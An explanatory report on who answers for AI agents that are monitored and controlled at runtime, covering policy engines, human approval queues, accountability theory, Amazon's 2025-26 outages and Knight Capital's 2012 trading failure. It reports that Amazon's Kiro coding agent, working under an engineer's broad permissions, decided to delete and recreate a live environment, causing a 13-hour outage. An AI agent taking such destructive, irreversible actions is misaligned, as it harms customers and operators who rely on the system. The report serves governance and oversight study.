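# Who Answers for an AI System That Is Monitored and Controlled While It Runs

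## Monitoring, enforcement and the people who answer for an AI system

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as database queries, payments or changes to code. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and draft reports. Because an agent acts on live systems, a mistake can move money or disclose a file before anyone has reviewed the action. Organisations therefore monitor their agents while they run, and increasingly use software that can block an action or hold it until a person decides whether to allow it. Because these tools change what people in an organisation can know and stop, they also change whom a board, a regulator or a court can reasonably ask to explain a failure.

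### What an agent does, and where people can intervene

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe an agent's work as a path, a sequence of steps each with a type, an input and an output. A step may be a call to the language model, the use of a tool such as a database or an email system, or a handover to another agent. After each step, the model takes in the result and picks the next step. Nobody sets the sequence in advance, so the same agent may take two different paths when given the same task twice. A path can have anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands.

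A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to issue refunds. A customer writes that a sofa arrived with a broken frame. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, decides on an amount, instructs the payment system and replies to the customer. No one reviews refunds of up to $1,000 before they go out. For larger refunds, a named customer service supervisor must approve the payment before it goes out, using a screen that shows the amount, the order number and a one-sentence explanation from the agent.

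The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement, ranging from a person approving every action to a person only observing. In one of its examples of the level closest to pure observation, a person approves payments above a set amount.

The retailer can intervene at several points on the path, and some interventions are much stronger than others. It can instruct the agent never to refund more than the purchase price, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that an instruction only makes a breach less likely and does not block it. Withholding access to the payment system reliably stops bad refunds, but it stops good ones too. Access rights also tend to ignore what the agent did earlier. Reading a customer database and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an email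 sent after reading the database may leak customer data. The retailer can also build checks into the agent's own code, but then nobody can audit or update them separately from the agent.

That leaves a policy engine, separate software that compares each proposed action with the organisation's rules before it is carried out. Kaptein and colleagues favour it because only such a check can take the earlier steps into account. Two of the three work for Kyvvu, a company that builds such an engine. Their paper reports no experiments, so their preference rests on argument alone.

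### Knowing and deciding

Runtime monitoring means observing what an AI system does while it is in use. Runtime enforcement means checking an action before it takes effect and then allowing it, blocking it or holding it for a person to review.

The retailer's staff might learn from a dashboard that refunds doubled overnight. Whether anyone acts on this depends on who reads the dashboard, how soon, and whether that person is allowed to switch the agent off. Enforcement removes the delay by holding the payment until the check is over. A check that comes afterwards can detect and record a violation, as Kaptein and colleagues put it, but cannot prevent one. An organisation that rents an agent can sometimes only monitor it, because the supplier provides logs but no way to intercept an action.

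In practice the two functions overlap, because software that examines every action can also write down what it examined. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, treat enforcement as one of the main sources of evidence for a later audit, whatever the decision on the action itself. (Which facts that evidence must contain is a separate matter.)

The difference between monitoring and enforcement matters for responsibility because the relevant human choice happens at a different time. If an organisation only monitors its system, the questions after a failure are about what people knew and what they did once they knew it. With enforcement, someone made the decisive choice earlier, when they set the system's limits. For example, a bad refund of $950 goes out because someone set the limit at $1,000, perhaps months earlier, and that person may never have heard of the customer.

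Holding an action for approval lets a person decide at the time, but Kaptein and colleagues doubt that this is as safe as it looks. A large number of agents can generate more requests than people can seriously review, and the steps leading up to a request may already contain the violation. A reviewer with little time and a lot of context to read may become a "rubber stamp". IMDA has a related worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while. It advises keeping requests short and making the risk plain. It also advises tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, since a supervisor who accepts every refund within two seconds is probably not reviewing them.

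### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a superior, a court or an audit office. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of "accountable", which is loose and often meant as a compliment, and it lets people check whether accountability exists in a given case.

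For Bovens, people are held to account, rather than merely supplying information, only if they may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many public audit offices, for example, can expose waste but leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also fits companies fairly well, because executives answer to a board and the company answers to regulators and courts.

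The definition excludes some things that organisations like to count as accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Control is not enough either, because orders, incentives and laws can direct conduct without anyone having to justify it. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, and a policy engine that blocks a payment is control in this wider sense. The retailer could have excellent enforcement and hardly any accountability if nobody outside the team that runs the engine ever asks why it has those rules.

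Responsibility for a task is the duty to do a piece of work, such as keeping the approval queue running. An executive can delegate that work to an engineer and still have to explain to the board why the queue failed. Legal liability concerns what the law can make a person or company pay or suffer. Bovens counts courts as the least ambiguous kind of forum, because detailed legal standards already exist. But an executive may lose a job over a failure that broke no law, and a company may pay compensation for a failure that no individual has to explain.

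Nian and colleagues use "accountable" in a more technical sense, for a system that lets an auditor determine whether it complied with policy and trace responsibility for violations. The chain of responsibility may run from a user through an agent and a tool to an outside service, perhaps with a human approval on the way, and it can end at a piece of software. Tracing the chain helps to find the fault, but software cannot justify its conduct to a board or face consequences, so a person or an organisation still has to answer for what it does.

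It is often unclear which person should answer for an AI system. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to work out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or start with the person at the top and have questions passed down the hierarchy. It can in theory pick any member to answer for everyone, though Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each individual by their actual contribution. Bovens considers this last approach morally far more adequate, but it needs the most evidence. Courts and regulators often hold the organisation to account, which spares them from identifying individuals but can leave open indefinitely who inside it was at fault.

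### Who does what at the retailer

The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider is the software company that developed the agent and sells it. Real supply chains are longer, and IMDA also lists the developer of the underlying model and the suppliers of platforms and tools. IMDA holds that the deployer remains accountable for what its agents do. It advises deployers to set out each party's obligations in the contract, and to restrict the agent's use or consider another supplier if the supplier discloses too little.

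Inside the organisation, the usual scheme for dividing duties comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work within the organisations they examine. In its position paper on the Three Lines Model, which dates from 2020 with an update in 2024, the IIA gives the first line to those who deliver products and services and manage the risks of doing so. The second line supplies expertise, monitoring and challenge on risk. The third is internal audit, which assesses the work of the other two and reports to the board. The board itself has no number. Applied to the refund agent, the scheme looks like this:

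| Who | Part in the refund agent | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets how much risk the retailer accepts and questions the executives | Governing body |
| Executives | Decided that an agent may issue refunds and signed off the $1,000 limit | Management |
| Product owner | Runs the agent as part of customer service and manages the approving supervisor | First line |
| Control team | Operates the policy engine and keeps its logs | First or second line |
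| Risk function | Proposed the $1,000 limit and can challenge the product owner | Second line |
| Internal audit | Tests whether the approvals work and reports to the board | Third line |
| Outside auditor | Gives regulators or the board a further opinion | External assurance |

PwC Singapore divided responsibility in a similar way for a real system, which IMDA includes as a case study. In the system, three agents draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner answers for responsible use and adequate human oversight, a technology risk team advises on controls, and a development unit builds and monitors the application. Specialists review each draft before anyone relies on it. The stakes are lower than with payments because a bad draft does no harm until somebody uses it.

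The control team's row is vague because the model doesn't clearly place the team in one line. A team that writes rules and challenges the product owner is doing second-line work. If it also operates the software that stops payments, it runs part of the business process. The IIA allows organisations to blend the first two lines, and stresses that the lines are roles and not departments. In July 2026 it replaced the position paper with a statement addressed mainly to boards. The governance writer Norman Marks complains in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* (2026) that the new description of the second line is broad enough to include almost anyone. One of his examples is information security, which designs and runs controls while also advising others on theirs. A team in charge of a policy engine is in much the same position.

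This matters when the board wants to know whether the engine works. According to the 2024 text, second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. If the control team tells the board that its own engine performs well, that assurance therefore comes from management. Internal audit can give more independent assurance only if it stays out of running the engine. Under the earlier paper, it declines to give assurance on activities it recently managed. In the 2026 statement, the IIA again requires safeguards where the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties.

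### The nearest human

The supervisor who approves large refunds has no row in the table, but after a bad payment the supervisor's name will be the easiest to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

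One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, which Elish does not dispute, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The automated system had that information, while the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also put up with a recurring fault in the filters instead of shutting down the reactor to fix it.

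Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board, is a harder case. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up when they needed to lower it. They had enough information to recover, but alarms sounded when they did the right thing, and the control sticks didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. Much American coverage focused on the pilots. US aviation rules likewise make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish writes that control has spread out but "responsibility has not scaled accordingly".

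Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the software and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault. Blame seems more likely to fall on the operator when an accident is sudden and public. A few well-known accidents cannot establish how often this happens, and Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mostly in America, rather than legal liability. Still, the warning closely fits human approval of an AI system's actions. IMDA wants the people who oversee agents to remain accountable alongside the organisation, which is reasonable only if those people have the information and time to refuse approval.

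Four questions help test whether they do, in the refund example and in any real incident, law or audit. Who could see what the system was doing, early enough to matter? Who had both the authority and a working way to stop it? What was recorded that someone who was not there could check? Who had to answer for it, and to whom? At the retailer, the control team sees every step and keeps the log. The product owner can have the agent switched off. The supervisor sees three items on a screen and can refuse one payment at a time.

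## Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026 and the new approval rules

Amazon makes and sells AI coding tools, and its own engineers use them. When one of these tools breaks something inside the company, Amazon is both provider and deployer. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amazon had several outages that journalists linked to its AI tools. The company disputed much of the reporting, and the disagreement was mostly about who or what was at fault.

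### The Cost Explorer interruption

In mid-December 2025, some customers in mainland China lost access to AWS Cost Explorer for 13 hours. Customers of AWS (Amazon Web Services), the part of Amazon that rents out computing power, use Cost Explorer to track their spending. Two months later the Financial Times published an account from four people familiar with the matter, which The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays. According to that account, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes to the system, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the service runs.

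On 20 February 2026 Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company also stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and said that no customer had contacted it about the event.

The two accounts partly overlap. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon accepts that its AI tools were involved, which it called a "coincidence", and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The statement also calls the interruption "brief" without giving its duration, which was reportedly 13 hours.

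Amazon does dispute the cause, and the claim that AWS had a second outage. Employees had told the Financial Times about another incident, this one involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so there was a second event, and Amazon's denial is about which part of the company it affected.

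### Whose error was it?

Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage with the same permissions. That is true, and the company's remedy is consistent with it. AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use, whether or not an engineer works with AI.

But people set permissions with a particular user in mind. A company may let an experienced engineer delete a live system because it trusts the engineer not to do so without good reason. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. Kiro therefore had permissions that were based on trust in a person. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but this is hard to judge without the figures.

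"User error" also leaves unclear which user erred. It could be the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever defined the role, and Amazon doesn't specify which in its statement. If permissions were broader than expected, the people who manage access may well have made the more important mistake. In that case, calling it "user error" blames the person nearest the accident, much as Elish describes with the moral crumple zone.

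The phrase "user error" also matters commercially because Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. GeekWire observed that this makes any story about AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. Blaming user error clears the product and its provider of blame. Within Amazon, this only moves the fault from one part of the company to another. But AWS told The Decoder that users must configure which actions Kiro can take, so an outside customer that had the same accident would bear the fault alone.

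The engineer was apparently the only person who could have stopped the deletion. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. It is unclear from public accounts whether the engineer had switched those requests off or had approved the deletion, perhaps without understanding it. One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which fits the first possibility better. Even if the engineer had reviewed the deletion carefully, the approval would still have come from the person who wanted the job done. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, the newspaper reported, but it did not require this in the engineer's case.

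Amazon says it made peer review mandatory after the outages because it insists on learning even from small incidents. That explains the new rule but not why peer review wasn't mandatory before. One plausible explanation is that the existing checks applied to engineers' own changes and missed an agent working under an engineer's permissions. The risk could have been recognized without an outage, however. The senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that a tool probably shouldn't have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

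Amazon is not alone in this. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. (SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells software for checking code.) At Amazon, managers had also pushed engineers to use the tools. Engadget reported that the company had a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Executives chose that goal and could have required peer review before the tools spread, and "user error" does not cover either decision.

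Amazon wrote an internal analysis of the incident, and it has long reviewed failures through a process called Correction of Error. Managers involved in that process may know exactly who configured the role, but outsiders have only a company statement and anonymous sources, which are not enough to check Amazon's conclusion.

### The outages of March 2026

The next failures were far more expensive. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. On 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* gives the reported damage as 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March a six-hour failure locked shoppers out of checkout, prices and account information, with a reported loss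 of 6.3 million orders.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, turned the regular weekly operations meeting into a "deep dive" on the failures. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single change could cause widespread damage. It linked the trend to "Gen-AI assisted changes", as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported from the Financial Times. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. (Fortune (2026), in a later article, credits CNBC with that discovery.)

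In Bovens' terms the meeting was a forum, and people there are less likely to ask about a suspected cause if it was deleted from the papers beforehand. Drafts contain guesses, and someone may have checked this one and found that the evidence didn't support it. Someone may also have deleted it because they disliked how it looked. A note of who deleted it and why would show which happened.

On 11 March Amazon published its second correction of the Financial Times in three weeks. Amazon stated that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, took the two corrections as a sign that the company's communications had gone from "informing" to "coping".

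That count is consistent with much of the reporting. According to the forum post *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, Business Insider reported that an internal review had named Amazon Q as a primary contributor to the 2 March outage. If Amazon meant this incident, AI contributed to fewer than 2% of the order losses reported for the two days, and coverage that treated the whole week as an AI failure was badly out of proportion.

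Amazon's count doesn't refute the briefing note, however. The note described a trend going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon counted incidents from only about a week. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than "AI-written code". The engineer who followed the wiki advice made an AI-assisted change even if AI wrote none of the code.

Amazon also maintained that the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because the engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. In the same explanation, Amazon wrote that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". So part of the failure lies with whoever decides how much damage a single error can do, and that is unlikely to be the engineer who made it.

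### Two reported rules

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer to sign off all AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and it told Fortune (2026) that these engineers did not need senior sign-off. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary for business leaders, still describes the senior reviews as a step Amazon took and recommends that other companies do the same for critical systems.

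Business Insider reported a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems that directly affect shoppers. In the announcement quoted by NDTV, Treadwell described temporary measures that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store. Engineers working on these systems would have to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the Business Insider article, lists problems beyond AI, including corrupted data and bypassed authorisation requirements.

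Amazon's denial is consistent with the reset. The company denied having a rule aimed at engineers who use AI, whereas the reset seems to have covered changes to critical systems whether or not engineers used AI to make them. The evidence for extra approvals on those systems is fairly good, but the evidence for a general sign-off rule based on seniority is weak, so Amazon is a weak precedent for other companies considering such a rule.

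### What a signature changes

Either measure would put another person's name on a change. As with the retailer's supervisor, accountability shifts to that person only if they had a real chance to refuse the change. Otherwise, investigators mostly have one more person to blame.

In Amazon's own example, a senior engineer reviewing the change would have seen what the junior engineer proposed to do, but might not have seen that an AI tool had drawn the reason for it from an outdated wiki page. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have had to check the reasoning as well as the change. The reset's documentation requirement could help more here than the approval itself, if engineers record what they relied on.

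Sign-off may also weaken a norm that already works. Amazon's teams follow the rule "you build it, you own it", restated in All Things Distributed's *A return to two-pizza culture* (2026), so everyone knows who must explain a failure. A second signature from outside the team can make that less clear, because the author may rely on the reviewer to find mistakes while the reviewer assumes that the author has already looked. Anthropic's Claude Code team has a similar norm, "You land it, you own it", but instead of adding review, it tries to find the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, *How the Claude Code team does code review*, 2026).

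A reviewer cannot answer for a system in which one bad change stops customers from paying, or for a target that pushes engineers to use a tool before the safeguards exist. Treadwell conceded in writing that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. An executive who explains that to staff comes closer to accountability than another signature on the change would, but not as close as one who explains it to a forum that can impose consequences.

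### Do reviewers have the time?

The best evidence on review capacity comes from another company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output per engineer within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that colleagues can review, and merging it makes it part of the product.

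By April 2026 the firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

The remaining human reviews also became less detailed. He and colleagues separated reviews with a written comment from silent approvals and found that commented reviews fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. A compulsory sign-off at that firm would probably have led to more silent approvals, because its reviewers had already handled extra work that way.

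Yet the code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. Reviewers also still scrutinized AI-authored changes, which drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Perhaps much of the earlier human review caught few problems, or the automated reviewers were catching as many as people had.

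He and colleagues conclude only that the firm saw no sudden drop in quality. Many defects and incidents never lead to a revert, and the changes labelled as AI-authored may tend to be the safer ones. A revert rate also counts every change equally, but Amazon's reported losses on 5 March were more than fifty times those on 2 March. A company like Amazon could therefore keep its revert rate flat while its bad days became much worse.

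Other studies are mixed on whether AI-written code gets less scrutiny or needs more:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed AI pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.
- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds of human review. He and colleagues found no difference in rounds at their firm.
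- *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Its results do not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read. Amazon's reset was at least a decision of that kind. It concentrated extra approvals on some 335 systems, to focus reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm. A sign-off rule for all AI-assisted changes would spread that time thinly, especially at a firm where AI writes 90% of the changes.

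### After the 90 days

The reset was originally scheduled to end in June 2026. The March reports date from its beginning, so they don't show whether engineers followed it or whether Amazon later relaxed it. They do show that for the longer term Amazon planned to build what Briefly describes as "deterministic and agentic safeguards", meaning automatic checks with fixed rules and checks that AI agents carry out. The firm that He and colleagues studied made a similar change when it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Under such a scheme, the person to question after a bad change is often whoever decided what the checks would let through.

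By October Amazon was also rethinking what it asks of its engineers. In a memo published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), senior engineers called measures such as AI adoption and counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. But they found that these measures correlate well with results for now, and urged colleagues to adopt AI as soon as possible. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that the revised guideline puts results for customers ahead of how much AI an engineer uses. The memo's criticism applies equally to counting approvals. A manager would learn more about whether the March approvals did any good from the refusal rate, which IMDA advises tracking.

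## Knight Capital and the US rule on automated trading controls

On 1 August 2012, an old piece of code at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Its trading software was conventional and contained no language model, but the failure matters for AI agents because US law already required automatic checks on every order a broker sent to the stock market, and required the broker's chief executive to certify those checks each year. Amazon could decide how much to explain publicly after its outages, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, judged Knight against a written rule and published its findings.

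### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

A broker trades on an exchange under its own identifier and is legally responsible for every trade made under it. By 2010 some brokers were letting fast-trading customers, such as hedge funds, use their identifiers to send orders straight to the exchange. In "naked" access, nobody filtered these orders first, and the broker might not know what its customer was doing. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, partly to end naked access. The rule also covers orders that a broker sends through its own systems, as Knight did.

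The argument for checking orders in advance is mostly about speed. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates this with a trading algorithm that could place 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and kept ordering 300 shares at $20 each, and staff took two minutes to notice, it would already have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

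Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they look like duplicates. The rule makes this runtime enforcement compulsory but lets the broker choose the thresholds. The controls must be "reasonably designed" rather than infallible, so whether they met the standard can still be disputed after a failure.

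The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It may buy the software, pay the supplier to maintain it and even leave it running on the supplier's premises. But the broker must be able to watch the checks directly, and nobody else may adjust them except on its specific instruction. The supplier must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks, because otherwise, as the SEC put it, customers would "in effect, police themselves". Nor may a broker simply take a supplier's word that the software works, even if the supplier is a stock exchange. (A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. It keeps overall responsibility, and it cannot hand over the financial limits.)

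Under a rule like this, the retailer with the refund agent could buy its policy engine from any sufficiently independent supplier. But only the retailer could change the $1,000 limit, and it would have to check for itself whether the engine enforced the limit.

The rule also requires the broker to keep a written description of its controls, review their effectiveness at least once a year and document the review. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

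### The morning of 1 August 2012

The fullest public account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was a router called SMARS, which took a customer's order (the "parent"), split it into smaller "child" orders where necessary and sent those to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was updating SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August.

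The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the live servers. Power Peg originally included a counter that stopped the child orders once the market had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. For the next seven years, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was filled if anything had switched it on. The update then reused the setting that had once switched it on. A written rule to retest old code after changing it could have exposed the problem in 2005, but Knight had no such rule for SMARS.

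Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, because no procedure required it.

Knight had a written record of the fault nearly an hour and a half before the losses began. At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system began sending automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and no one was responsible for doing so.

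When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which repeatedly sent child orders for parent orders that the market had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that those parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. Knight checked orders for errors mostly before they reached SMARS, the router where the fault occurred. The firm had no adequate control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a comparison would have shown a couple of hundred orders going in and an enormous number coming out. Knight also capped how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the cap did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the opening for the exchange's opening auction.

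An enforced capital limit might still have contained the damage. The unexplained trades were collecting in a holding account, the 33 Account, for which Knight had set a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to anything that could reject an order. By the end, Knight unintentionally held about $3.5 billion of shares and a short position of about $3.15 billion in others, together more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight clearly knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had one that shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

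Senior staff noticed the positions growing on a monitoring tool called PMON as soon as the market opened. The tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know them already to recognise a breach. When trading was heavy, it also fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Because the 33 Account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the growing positions had come from.

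Nobody had told the technology team when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so they looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they undid the latest change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the old function run on those servers too.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 trades a second. In 37 of those stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors traded at prices the fault had distorted.

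### Why the SEC looked past the technician

The SEC agreed that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the episode, but it treated the missing check as the firm's failure. It dated Knight's violation from July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with the rule, more than a year before the technician missed a server. In the SEC's view, Knight broke the law by running SMARS without adequate limits, and would have broken it even if the technician had copied the code correctly.

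Blaming user error, as Amazon did over Cost Explorer, would therefore not have helped Knight much. Someone will eventually install something incorrectly, and the rule makes the broker responsible for limiting the consequences. Elish's moral crumple zone is less of a danger when the first legal question is about the firm's controls, and the order does not name the technician.

The SEC's criticism of how Knight reviewed its controls is probably the part of the order most useful to anyone who audits an AI system. Before the rule took effect, compliance, business and technology staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that those controls worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or notice that PMON could not stop an order. In audit terms, they looked at operating effectiveness but neglected design. They also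 recorded too little of their reasoning for later reviewers to spot the gaps.

The later reviews were not much better. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed. A senior member of the business unit concerned had to approve each review. In the terms of the Three Lines Model, this let the first line sign off on the second line's assessment of it. A compliance analyst was supposed to check the work twice a year, but had to rely on the same incomplete documents.

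Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million. The desk had kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after real trading resumed on Monday. Knight restricted the hours of the system involved, made it stop quoting prices after a trade and added an item to a checklist. These were reasonable repairs to one system, but Knight did not check more broadly whether other systems might also send erroneous orders, and the SEC concluded that it had reacted "narrowly". Knight's written description of its controls also omitted the same desk until July 2012.

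The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can hardly have been the main deterrent for other brokers. The settlement also required Knight to pay for an independent consultant, acceptable to the SEC's staff, to examine how it developed software, limited its trading and responded to incidents. The consultant had to give the report to Knight and the SEC at the same time, so Knight's managers could not edit it first. By the time of the settlement, Knight's parent company had combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

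### What the chief executive's signature added

Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the firm's controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed, but found a violation anyway because a firm can have a process for complying and still fail to comply.

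WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million* advised other brokers to consider whether their own certificates met the rule. That is sound legal advice, but the wording of Knight's certificate almost certainly made no difference on 1 August. The chief executive believed that the controls complied and thought he had certified this, so a correctly worded certificate would have been equally sincere and still wrong about the controls.

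More signatures did not help either. Before signing, the chief executive received a report on the firm's own reviews, with sub-certifications from eight senior employees. The report had a similar drafting error, and all eight also believed that Knight complied. Their sub-certifications were not independent checks, because all eight relied on the same reviews, which had never considered a malfunction in SMARS.

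Staff were still adding important systems to the written description of the controls that March, and the chief executive knew that revisions were pending. This could have made the chief executive hesitate to sign, since an executive without a complete list of the controls is badly placed to certify them. Refusing to sign until the list was finished would have been awkward, but the best argument for requiring a certificate is that it forces that sort of conversation.

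The SEC wanted the most senior manager to be responsible for the review, and it expected certification to make business and compliance staff talk to each other. Some commenters on the draft rule wanted a chief risk officer, a chief compliance officer or an outside firm to certify the review instead of the chief executive. Others objected that the requirement would be costly and would divert supervisors from other work. The SEC still required the chief executive to certify. A risk officer may well understand the controls better, but a chief executive can usually settle an argument between a trading desk that wants speed and an engineer who wants to connect a limit to the router.

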